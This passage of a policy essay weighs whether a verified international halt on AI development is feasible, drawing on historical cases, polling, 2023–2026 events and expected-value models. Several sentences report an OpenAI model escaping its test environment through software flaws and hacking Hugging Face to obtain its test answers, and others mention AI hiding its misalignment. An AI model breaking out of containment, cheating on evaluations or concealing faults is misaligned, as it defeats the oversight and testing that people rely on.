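Something similar could happen in AI politics. Employees of AI companies may keep quiet about their fears to keep their jobs, and officials may do so to avoid looking foolish. In July 2026, about 1,000 employees said in a petition that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic then more or less endorsed it. This looks a little like one of Kuran's cascades, since each signature made the next one safer. But an alarming incident that month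 may simply have changed people's minds, rather than leading them to reveal views they already held.

Even a real cascade in the United States would not determine what China does. The revolutions of 1989 spread partly because each one gave people in the next country evidence that Soviet troops would not intervene. A shift in American opinion might similarly reassure Chinese leaders, or it might tempt them to overtake the United States. People can also hide opposition to a halt, and some officials who talk about safety in public may privately want to win the race.

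Kuran's theory explains why a sudden change can surprise everyone. It gives no reason to expect any particular change, because it applies equally to the many unpopular policies and governments that survived.

### Estimating feasibility from past rates of change

Climate researchers have a more systematic method. Computer models can describe many ways of keeping global warming below 1.5°C, but critics often say that some of them are politically impossible. In a 2020 article on whether it was too late to meet that target, Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp break the problem into three questions: what exactly has to be done, what it would cost in each place, and whether the people who would have to do it can bear that cost. They complain that other researchers concentrate on benefits and motives, and so mistake what is desirable for what is feasible.

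Researchers use historical rates of change to help judge feasibility. They take one step in a model, such as closing coal plants in Asia, work out how fast it must happen, and look for the fastest comparable change on record. In a follow-up study of 105 countries from 1960 to 2018, Jewell, Cherp and Vadim Vinichenko found 147 episodes in which use of a fossil fuel fell by more than 5 percent in a decade. The fastest falls mostly came when countries replaced oil after the shocks of the 1970s. If a model requires a large country to move faster than any country ever has, the researchers treat that as a warning. Jewell and Cherp concluded that the necessary climate measures cost more than the relevant countries could bear, and that this would probably not change in time to avoid passing 1.5°C.

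The same method could be used on each step of a halt. MIRI's draft treaty gives countries 120 days to list and move all their larger groups of AI chips. Syria took about nine months in 2013 and 2014 to hand over the chemical weapons it had declared, and inspectors later found that it had not declared everything. Syria was at war, and chemical weapons are more dangerous to move than AI chips, but 120 days for the whole world still looks optimistic.

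However, past rates are of little use for predicting things that nobody has seriously tried. They may also be too low for a halt, because stopping an activity is usually faster than replacing it. Britain took twelve years to go from generating about 40 percent of its electricity from coal to closing its last coal plant, because it had to build other sources. By contrast, in the spring of 2020 governments cut world air travel by more than 90 percent within weeks, at enormous cost and without a treaty, although few people would have called that realistic at the start of the year.

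Closing borders during the pandemic was easier than halting AI would be, partly because a country that kept out infected travellers benefited even if its neighbours did not do the same. A country that stops AI development alone may fear that it is only helping its rival. The border restrictions were also temporary. They are good evidence that frightened governments can stop a profitable industry very quickly, but weak evidence that rival countries would keep one closed for decades.

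### How a judgement of impossibility can fulfil itself

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. She found it strange that they were willing to attempt extremely ambitious technical projects, such as working out how to control a superintelligence before anyone built one, but thought it hopeless to persuade people not to build one. She pointed out that societies already hold back many potentially valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and some medical research.

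Her examples do not show that a halt is likely, since a country can restrict genetically modified food without worrying that a rival will use it to dominate the world. Her complaint about method is stronger. When people call something impossible before trying it, they get no evidence about whether they were right. A campaign that nobody runs cannot succeed, and after ten years the lack of success looks like confirmation that it was impossible.

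The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies in a 1948 essay that made the phrase famous. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. A judgement that a halt is impossible could work similarly. Donors who believe it do not fund inspection technology, and researchers choose other careers. Officials who ask for options then receive none that would work, so they stop asking. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and follows whichever plausible plan is ready. If he was right, pessimism does most of its harm long before the crisis, when it affects which plans are developed.

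Pessimism could also affect the negotiations directly. In one case from the earlier model of an AI race, a government should halt if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. Two governments that are each 50 percent sure would therefore both halt, but if their advisers persuaded them that the chance was only 40 percent, both would race and the advisers would appear to have been right.

The AI Futures Project uses this kind of reasoning to explain why it recommends a plan it does not expect governments to adopt. It argues in its scenario that if enough people advocate something good, "it can happen". Mowshowitz answers the objections that America or China would never agree with "Not with that attitude", and adds in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that anyone sure they would never agree should be looking for an alternative.

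The project may have strengthened the pessimism it was meant to overcome. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the scenario, objected that presenting AI as a race with China reinforces a harmful story, since a country that loses control of its AI has won nothing. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. Kokotajlo's team had used the language of a race because policymakers in Washington already think that way. Mowshowitz also dislikes the race framing, but expects that most readers would dismiss a scenario without it. Kokotajlo also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until China agrees to a deal. He now thinks that serious American regulation would be easier to pass first and would make a deal more likely.

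This second premise is true, but how much it matters depends on who is making the judgement. A president who calls a halt impossible can make it so, and the head of a leading AI company can make it much harder. One researcher's private pessimism has hardly any effect. Belief also doesn't help with every obstacle. Hidden data centres are no easier to find because people are optimistic, although someone who is optimistic may be more willing to fund the tools for finding them. Too much optimism could do harm if AI companies neglected safety research because they expected a treaty to save them.

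### What people expected and what happened, 2023–2026

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. The same month, a reporter at a White House briefing asked about Yudkowsky's warning that AI could kill everyone on Earth, and people in the room laughed.

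By the end of that year, the United States and China had both signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that acknowledged a risk of catastrophic harm from AI. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much more radical statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

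Opinion polls suggest that many Americans agree. When the institute surveyed 2,000 adults for the launch of its statement, 64 percent said that companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never develop it. Only 5 percent wanted development as fast as possible. The institute was campaigning for that answer, but other pollsters have found similar attitudes. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found that 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. In 2025, the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

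Polls like these are a poor guide to policy. In the early 1980s, around 70 percent of Americans supported a mutual nuclear weapons freeze with the Soviet Union in polls. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a freeze the next year. President Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in the 1984 election. People can sincerely support a policy but vote on other issues. This obstacle would disappear if AI became the main issue of the 2028 presidential election, as it does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which is also a forecast.

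The government's own actions have been more surprising. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it said people could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue on rival systems. In July, Mowshowitz wrote that the government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

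The suspension shows that an American government can cut customers off from a leading company's models at short notice. It is much weaker evidence about whether a halt is feasible, because the order restricted the use of particular models, not the development of better ones. By November, Anthropic was preparing to train its next model. The essay treats the case as evidence against a pause because the capability had already spread to competitors. This is a good objection to stopping one company but a weaker one to stopping them all.

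Congress has discussed stricter limits on AI than it has passed. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason in November 2026, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the title suggests, critics think the definition of a precursor would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January. About 2 percent of bills in recent Congresses have passed. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

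AI companies also changed their position. Kokotajlo says they basically planned to race until mid-2026. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses as a proposed slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' upcoming meeting. Its full headline also advised readers not to count them out. Ten days later, both leaders rejected the calls to slow down.

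Nobody kept a register of what sceptics predicted in 2023, so the table lists six forecasts that a reasonable sceptic could have made early that year.

| Sceptical forecast | What had happened by early December 2026 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| No leading company will pause training for six months | None did, though Anthropic delayed one training run by at least six weeks | Yes |
| Leading companies will not support limits on their own pace | OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed their employees' petition | No |
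| American and Chinese leaders will not discuss catastrophic risks from AI | The two countries signed a declaration in 2023 and set up a dialogue in 2026 | No |
| Washington will not make a leading company withdraw a model | The Commerce Department did so in June 2026 | No |
| Congress will not ban superintelligence | Two members introduced a bill | Yes, so far |
| The United States and China will not agree to limit AI development | They have agreed no limit | Yes, so far |

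The score of three to three means nothing, because a different choice of forecasts would change it, but the pattern is more informative. The sceptic was wrong about statements, talks and an order to a single company, but right about everything that would have required a large sacrifice from a government or the whole industry. One could have predicted roughly this from Jewell and Cherp's emphasis on costs. People who cite the surprises of 2026 as evidence that a halt is feasible are therefore mostly citing steps that required little sacrifice. Such steps can lead to more demanding ones, but they did not in the case of the nuclear freeze.

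### The odds that Plan A's authors give it

The AI Futures Project has published probabilities for its own recommendation, which few advocates do. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates by five of the scenario's authors, including Kokotajlo, from one of its supplements. The last column gives Kokotajlo's revised August figures, as his Lawfare interviewer stated them.

| Course of action | Range across five authors | Kokotajlo, before and after revision |
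|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 15%, then 18% |
| Plan B: sabotage of China's AI development | 8–15% | |
| Plan C, with domestic regulation | 8–25% | |
| Plan C, without domestic regulation | 10–20% | |
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 30%, then 20% |

Plan S, the shutdown, has no row in the table because the authors count it under "other", so their figures include no separate probability for a halt. The 5 to 20 percent mentioned earlier, from 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is slightly higher than the range in the table, perhaps because it also covers similar plans.

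Kokotajlo revised his estimates after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July 2026. The model escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to its test. The 80,000 Hours interview describes this as several known kinds of misbehaviour combining in one real event.

The incident lowered Kokotajlo's probability for racing (Plan D) by ten percentage points but raised his probability for a deal (Plan A) by only three. If his probabilities add up to 100 percent, the other seven points went to other outcomes, such as sabotage, domestic regulation or a shutdown. He seems to expect frightening incidents to make governments unwilling to race at full speed, but not necessarily willing to cooperate. That is plausible, since a frightened government may also decide to hold its rival back by force.

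These numbers deserve some weight, but not much. Several of the authors have good forecasting records, including Greenblatt, who finished second out of 413 entries in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. But predicting test scores and revenues is different from predicting diplomacy, and the authors want their plan to succeed. Their estimates for Plan A also differ by a factor of five, even though they worked on the same scenario for about a year. That gap suggests that nobody can estimate the likelihood of such a deal very precisely.

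### Why uncertainty does not make a halt likely

Defenders of the set-aside argument can accept most of this and still think that a halt has little chance, because politics also produces surprises that make cooperation harder. Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, the United States and Britain declined to sign a mild statement on AI that about 60 countries had accepted at a summit in Paris. That December, Trump ordered his administration to challenge state laws regulating AI. Anyone who expects more surprises in the next three years should expect some of them to make cooperation harder too.

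People also remember the changes that happened better than those that didn't. They remember the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 as proof that the impossible can happen, but in June of that year the Chinese government crushed a protest movement that had also grown very quickly. In 1949, more than 100 members of the US House of Representatives supported a resolution to make world federation an aim of American foreign policy. Einstein supported the movement, and atomic bombs had recently destroyed two cities. World federation never happened, and few people now remember the resolution. Most things that look very unlikely do not happen, including many that have famous supporters and a good argument behind them.

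A formula makes it easier to see how much doubt should count. Let m be the probability that a sceptic's reasoning gives to a halt, u the chance that this reasoning is unsound, and b the probability that one would give to a halt without it. The overall probability is then

u × b + (1 − u) × m.

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a halt at 0.1 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the sceptic's reasoning is unsound, and in that case the chance of a halt (b) is 10 percent. The overall chance is then about 1.1 percent, eleven times the sceptic's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the reasoning is unsound. Someone who claims a probability of 0.1 percent therefore needs to be extremely sure of their reasoning, and nothing in the record of political forecasting justifies being that sure.

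The same formula limits what critics of the sceptic can claim. If u rises to 50 percent, the result is still only about 5 percent, and even complete distrust of the sceptic raises it no higher than b. Arguing for a probability of 30 or 40 percent requires positive evidence that a halt is likely. It is also wrong to start from 50 percent on the grounds that a halt will either happen or not. "No halt" covers many different futures, including a race, a slowdown, a war and simple muddle, and ignorance is no reason to think a halt is as likely as all of those together.

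Specific obstacles are better evidence that a halt is unrealistic than a general feeling that nothing so dramatic ever happens. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. The Australian Institute of International Affairs essay identifies mistrust as the obstacle and recommends restraints that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal force and direct lines of communication in a crisis. Trump and Xi agreed to similar measures in the autumn of 2026, which counts in favour of the essay's diagnosis. A halt is harder because, for most governments, it makes sense only if others stop too.

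Negotiators can respond to this kind of obstacle by changing the terms or improving the inspections, then seeing whether the other side changes its position. More statements and polls should shift a sceptic's estimate of whether a halt is feasible very little, because they have already multiplied without producing any limit on development. An agreement that restricted even one American and one Chinese training run, with foreign inspectors checking both, should shift it a great deal, because each government would have given up something it valued on the basis that it could check the other.

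## How to weigh scenarios when feasibility is uncertain

Until governments sign an agreement like that, people choosing between technical work and work on a halt have to guess how much they could achieve. In the earlier worked example, a unit of coordination work was as valuable as a unit of technical work if it added 1.25 percentage points to the chance of a halt. The example treated that increase, x, as a known number. But many people think work on a halt is probably futile but has some chance of mattering a great deal.

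### Averaging over possible effects

Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a unit of coordination work would add only 0.1 points to the chance of a halt, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would add 20, perhaps because governments are much closer to agreeing than they appear. The expected value of x is then

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.09 points.

In half of the cases in the example, only a halt averts catastrophe, and a halt leads to survival in 80 percent of those. The expected gain in survival from coordination work is therefore 0.4 × 2.09, or about 0.84 points, compared with 0.5 for technical work. This makes coordination work the better choice, even though it will most likely achieve almost nothing.

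No single researcher could add 20 points in a year, but the comparison depends only on the ratios between the effects. Dividing every effect by a thousand would be closer to one person's influence and would leave coordination work ahead by the same proportion.

Using only the most likely value of x gives a very different answer. With x at 0.1, coordination work gains 0.04 points and looks far worse than technical work. But nearly all of the value of coordination work comes from the 10 percent of cases this leaves out, so even a well-founded belief that a halt is unrealistic can lead to a bad decision.

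This result depends on coordination work doing little harm, though. A failed campaign for a halt might turn AI companies against safety researchers or drive out the companies' most careful employees, which would lower the chance of survival in the scenario where technical work would have been enough. If a unit of coordination work lowers that chance by 1 point, its expected gain falls by half a point, from 0.84 to 0.34, and technical work is again the better choice. The same is true of any reduction above about 0.67 points.

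Coordination work that does no harm needs at least a 6 percent chance of adding 20 points to beat technical work. If it does 1 point of harm, it needs at least a 12 percent chance. Nobody can reliably tell a 6 percent chance from a 12 percent chance in international politics, so the calculation cannot settle which kind of work is better. But because 1 point of harm doubles the required chance, people who argue about whether a halt is likely should probably spend more time on how much damage a failed attempt would do.

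### Technical work is uncertain too

The comparison so far is unfair because it gives coordination work a small chance of great success but assumes that technical work always adds 1 point. Alignment research can also fail, or succeed spectacularly. Suppose a unit of it has a 90 percent chance of adding 0.5 points and a 10 percent chance of adding 15, perhaps because a new method turns out to work on much more capable systems. The average is 1.95 points in scenarios where technical work can suffice, so the expected gain across all scenarios is 0.98, more than coordination work's 0.84.

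Technical work can also do harm. If a unit of it lowered the chance of a halt by 0.5 points, for example by hiding faults that would have alarmed governments, its expected gain would fall by 0.2 points.

| Assumptions | Coordination work | Technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely effect of coordination work, fixed effect of technical work | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Uncertain effect of coordination work only | 0.84 | 0.50 |
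| The same, and coordination work can do harm | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Uncertain effects of both, no harm from either | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Uncertain effects of both, and both can do harm | 0.34 | 0.78 |

Technical work wins in four of the five cases, but that means little because the numbers are invented. The more important result is that the answer changes depending on which kind of work is assumed to have a chance of a breakthrough. Enthusiasts tend to imagine the best case for their own field in detail and assume an average outcome for everyone else's. Anyone making this comparison should write down a range of effects, including harmful ones, for both kinds of work.

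### Small chances of large effects

Critics may object that this method could justify almost anything. If a 10 percent chance of a large effect can outweigh probable failure, perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of an even larger one can too. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with an astronomical sum. However little you trust him, he can name a sum large enough to make handing it over look like a good bet.

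The worked example is partly protected against this because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. If the chance of a halt is now 3 percent, work can add at most 97 percentage points. To match technical work, coordination work would need at least a 1.3 percent chance of adding all 97 points, which is far more than one in a million.

The protection is much weaker for an individual. If a year of one person's technical work adds a thousandth of a point, a chance of about one in 78,000 of single-handedly bringing about a halt would match it. Some people would ignore a chance that small. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything below one in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying within the next day. But hardly anyone who followed that rule would vote in a national election, because the chance that one vote decides the result is usually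 smaller than that.

A rule like Buffon's makes more sense when applied to the whole effort. If a thousand people working together on a halt have a 10 percent chance of making a large difference, each of them can count a share of that chance, just as a voter can. Someone with a private scheme that has one chance in a million can't reason this way, because the scheme would remain hopeless even if a thousand people joined.

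Large estimates are also suspect for a statistical reason. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described the "optimizer's curse": people who pick the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed, because that option is often the one they overestimated the most. Estimates of influence on world politics contain especially large errors, so they need a larger correction. If the 20 points in the example came mostly from imagination, cutting them to 10 would be reasonable. Coordination work would then gain 0.44 points, just behind technical work's original 0.5.

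### Finding out whether a halt is feasible

People who are unsure how much coordination work can achieve could try to find out before committing themselves. Suppose a group can spend one unit of effort on learning whether x is 0.1 or 20. One time in ten, it learns that coordination work is worth 8 points of survival a unit and puts everything into that. Otherwise it does technical work, worth 0.5. On average, each later unit is worth

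0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25 points,

compared with 0.84 without the investigation. The investigation pays for itself if the group has at least three units left afterwards.

If coordination work also loses 1 point where technical work suffices, investigating is even more worthwhile. The group would otherwise do technical work worth 0.5 points a unit. After the investigation, each unit is worth 1.2 points on average, so a single unit makes up for the effort spent investigating. In this example, at least, people who set halt-dependent scenarios aside have more reason to investigate than people already working on a halt.

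Some ways of investigating a policy's feasibility take few resources, though none would give such a clear answer. The AI Futures Project recommends "scenario scrutiny", which is trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds. Authors who find this difficult learn that the policy is less likely to work than they had thought, or that it has side effects its supporters never mentioned. The project thinks most AI policy proposals would fail. Larsen wants people to write such scenarios for Plan A's rivals, because nobody has published one in nearly as much depth as Plan A's. A skilled writer can make a bad plan sound plausible, so the method works best when critics of the plan join in.

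Experiments would be more convincing. Engineers could try to hide a forbidden training run from inspectors in a willing company's data centre, or retired American and Chinese officials could try to agree on the text of a capability limit. Either exercise could be informative even if it failed. But if AI takes over AI research in 2027, a three-year study of whether a halt is feasible would come too late to be useful. Larsen also cautions that many of his suggested research questions matter only in a world that has already slowed AI a great deal, so answering them would provide little evidence about whether that slowdown will happen.

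### Preparing for a sudden change in political will

Preparation can be valuable even if nobody can influence when governments become willing to act. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Dave Kasten compares current opinions on Plan A's chances to predictions made in January 2020 about the unemployment benefits that Trump approved that spring. The pandemic soon made such predictions irrelevant. Mowshowitz adds that better planning in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, even though almost everyone would have dismissed the planners as crazy.

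A plan can be useful without being complete. *Total research transparency would be nice* praises the AI Futures Project for working out how governments could quickly make a crude stopgap deal and strengthen it later. Frightened governments are likely to start with something crude anyway, so planners should find out which shortcuts are safe.

Preparations that last are worth more because nobody knows when the political will to halt AI might appear. If governments have a 10 percent chance each year of becoming willing, work that stays useful for one year has a 10 percent chance of still being useful when they do, and work that stays useful for five years has a 41 percent chance. A tested inspection device probably lasts fairly well, but a draft treaty with numerical limits on compute goes out of date as algorithms improve, and good relations with officials may end at the next election.

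Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who think the danger is exaggerated and people who expect disaster could agree now on a list of alarming events, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of these happened within a set period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown or pause. Both groups would accept because each expects to be proved right about whether the events will happen.

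Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would keep it, since people have carried on past earlier warnings with little thought. Legislators could partly address this by passing a law that gives the government specific powers once a chosen event occurs, although a later legislature could repeal it. Choosing the events is harder. A system that hid its misalignment might not trigger any of them in time. Using a capability as the trigger, such as AI that can do most AI research, would give an earlier warning, but companies could more easily dispute whether AI had reached it.

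### Steps that help in several scenarios

Vitalik says he has no idea whether AI will remain an ordinary technology or become superintelligent within a few years. He therefore favours work that is worth doing in either case, such as making software more secure and societies more resistant to pandemics. Mowshowitz agrees that this work is good but thinks it would be far from enough if superintelligence arrived soon. Steps that help in every scenario often help only a little and are not enough in any of them.

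Verifying how people use AI chips may be a better focus when feasibility is uncertain, because a halt, a slowdown, a pause agreed between companies and a national limit on compute would all need it. It is also fairly cheap. The interview by Rodriguez and Cox puts the initial hardware at less than 10 billion dollars, and the added cost at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

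Suppose a unit of verification work adds 0.6 points to the chance of a halt, less than half of what coordination work needs to match technical work in the original example. Suppose it also adds 0.6 points to the chance of survival if technical work suffices, because companies that can check on each other are less afraid to slow down for safety. Its expected gain is then 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.54 points, slightly more than technical work's 0.5. This gain also depends much less on how hard alignment is. Someone certain that survival requires a halt should value a unit of verification work at 0.48 points and a unit of technical work at 0, and someone certain that technical work suffices should value them at 0.6 and 1.

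Kokotajlo lists smaller policies that governments could adopt without a treaty, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, building AI expertise in government, and limiting the share of compute that companies use for research, for example to 20 percent. He also wants the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. Most of these policies would be useful even without a halt, and several would make one easier.

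Transparency looks like another step of this kind, but its value depends on who can see what. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who does not agree with all of Plan A, particularly likes its emphasis on openness. But a company cannot take back a method it has published, and hidden projects could use it. Letting auditors inspect research in confidence would provide some of the same protection and let governments choose secrecy or openness later. This would help independent researchers less, because they could not study what the auditors had seen.

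### Diminishing returns and different skills

The earlier formula compares one more unit of each kind of work, but it doesn't determine how a whole community should divide its people. If we assume for simplicity that each doubling of a field's workforce adds the same amount to the chance of survival, the best division is proportional to the value of a doubling in each field. If doubling the number of people working on coordination is worth only a quarter as much as doubling the number in technical work, a fifth of the people should still work on coordination.

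If the first few people in a field contribute the most, no useful field should be empty, which is a strong argument against completely ignoring scenarios that depend on a halt. The assumption may fail for very small groups, though. Three engineers can probably build a prototype inspection device, but a campaign that would change a country's law with three thousand people may achieve nothing with three. When each added person at first contributes more than the last, a community should either commit enough people to reach a useful size or leave the work alone.

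Differences in skill can matter more than differences in opinion. An expert on the inner workings of language models might be twice as good as average at technical work and half as good at coordination, while a former arms inspector might have the opposite strengths. If we use the original value of 0.5 for technical work and the first uncertain estimate of 0.84 for coordination, the expert gains 1.0 points from technical work and 0.42 from coordination. The inspector gains 0.25 and 1.67. The expert is therefore right to choose technical work and the inspector coordination, even if they agree on every probability.

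Some technical people can also help with a halt without becoming diplomats. Kokotajlo wants those who understand hardware to build verification devices, tools for auditing without exposing private data, and kits that would restrict existing data centres to running permitted models. He thinks AI companies should set up divisions for this work.

### Recommending what governments will probably refuse

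Most people who work on AI policy give advice rather than make decisions. They have to choose whether to recommend the policy they think is best or the best one a government would accept.

In 1986, Jackson and Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is asked to review a book. He ought to accept and write the review, but if he accepted, he would never write it. Philosophers have disagreed since then about whether he should accept. Jackson and Pargetter think he should decline, because what he ought to do now depends on what he would really do later, a position called actualism. Possibilists think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do and his laziness doesn't excuse him.

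Jackson and Pargetter add that the professor ought to accept and write the review, although he ought not to accept it. Ordinary good advice can take a similar form, even though it sounds contradictory. A friend might tell him that it would be best to accept the review and write it, but that he should decline today if he isn't going to write it. Similarly, an adviser can tell a government that it would be best to sign a halt and comply with it, but that it should not sign if it intends to keep inspectors out. A government that hears only the second part never learns what its adviser thinks is best. Unlike the professor, whose laziness is fixed by the terms of the story, a government may change its mind, sometimes because of the advice.

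An adviser also has to consider what would happen if a government followed only part of the advice. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse. In a standard example, a monopoly's factories pollute, but its high prices reduce sales and therefore pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would normally be good, but if the government cannot tax pollution, the harm from added pollution could outweigh the benefit of lower prices.

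Plans for slowing AI raise the same problem, since half of a good plan may be worse than none. Greenblatt considers Plan A fairly robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, because verification and very strong transparency would provide much of its benefit. Its provision for adding more chips looks less robust. According to *Executive summary*, Larsen thinks building more data centres during the deal makes sense only if scaling quickly brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and each side can reliably destroy the other's new chips. If one of these conditions failed, governments that followed the rest of the plan could end up in a more dangerous race than before. The plan should therefore specify which parts a government must not adopt without the others.

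Kokotajlo gives several reasons for recommending what would be good, even to people who will probably not listen. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of AI companies see themselves as a lesser evil than their rivals. It accepts that people should generally choose the lesser evil, but does not want to advocate a strategy with a high chance of ending in extinction or dictatorship. Alexander, who worked on the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that Kokotajlo also sees the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether the result is at least as good as Plan A.

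Advisers also have a duty to be honest. An expert who is asked what would make AI safe but answers with what Congress might pass misleads people about the danger. If every expert did this, leaders might believe modest measures were enough because nobody had told them otherwise.

But advisers can lose influence by recommending policies that are unlikely to be adopted. Suppose that recommending a halt raises its chance from 2 to 3 percent, and that a halt is worth 40 points of survival, as in the worked example. The recommendation then gains 0.4 points. Suppose it also makes officials less willing to listen about an audit law worth 3 points. If the law's chance falls from 40 to 38 percent, the loss is only 0.06 points, and the adviser is clearly right to recommend the halt. If the law's chance falls by more than about 13 percentage points, the adviser should not have recommended it. Organisations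 can limit this loss of influence by dividing the work, with some asking for a halt and others negotiating over audits.

Scenarios also have a disadvantage as advice because they can blur recommendations and predictions. Richard Ngo complains that *AI 2040* mixes realism and hope, which makes it hard to tell which events its authors want and which they merely expect. They answer that adopting Plan A is a recommendation and the consequences they describe are predictions, and they published a supplement to help readers separate the two. Few officials will read the supplement, so an adviser would do better to state the best policy, the odds of getting it and the fallback on one page.

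### Whether pursuing a pause backfires

Some opponents think campaigning for a halt is dangerous. In 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in detail that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. Belrose thought campaigners should judge the pause governments would realistically adopt, not the one campaigners would choose. Such a pause would leave out some countries and allow companies to keep improving chips.

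Much of Belrose's case was about alignment research, which a pause would have limited to testing ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models. Belrose thought that GPT-4 was already well aligned and that earlier researchers, who had no such system to study, had produced little of value. Belrose also expected research to move underground or to countries with looser rules while chips kept improving. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, so AI could advance suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended.

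Part of this case is out of date. A halt today would leave researchers with much more capable systems to study than GPT-4. Vitalik points out in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Belrose's confidence in the alignment of existing models also looks less justified after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July. But the basic point about research still holds. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked in 2026 what anyone could have worked out about making Mythos safe if companies had paused in 2023, and supporters of a pause need to answer that question.

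Larsen replies that Plan A lets companies scale quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and pauses only then, so researchers would have very strong systems to work with. This addresses Belrose's worry about research but makes the worry about chips worse, as Davidson's objection to Plan A shows. MIRI's earlier stop and research ban would do roughly the opposite, easing the worry about chips but leaving researchers less to learn from.

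Belrose also feared that a government strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny. The writer Ramez Naam similarly complains that Plan A has anti-authoritarian intentions but "profoundly authoritarian" proposals. Kokotajlo replies in effect that the plan creates no global regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies while other countries checked that it did. The AI Futures Project adds that a race could also end in tyranny, since a tiny group might control the only superintelligent AI. Plan A would therefore probably reduce the risk of tyranny if superintelligence is coming soon, and increase it if not.

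Belrose's distinction between an ideal pause and a realistic one is still the most useful part of the argument. Campaigners who ask for a verified global halt may get a national ban with no limits on chips. But so far, companies and governments have responded to alarm about AI with measures too small to do the damage Belrose described. A six-week delay to one training run, for example, is unlikely to drive much research abroad.

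### Stopping alone and keeping a fallback

A sharper dispute about backfiring began in autumn 2026. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticised a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). He describes it as the view that AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if their rivals carry on. On this view, employees who share the concern, including those who work on alignment, should resign, and a country such as the United States should ban or heavily restrict AI even if China continues to race.

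Alexander supports a global pause but wants a fallback in case it fails. In his fallback, the companies that care most about alignment would get as far ahead as possible and then pause together for as long as their lead lasted. They would use the pause to do alignment research with systems close to superintelligence, and release a superintelligence just before their less careful rivals caught up. He complains that some campaigners would damage this fallback for "infinitesimal" increases in the chance of a global pause.

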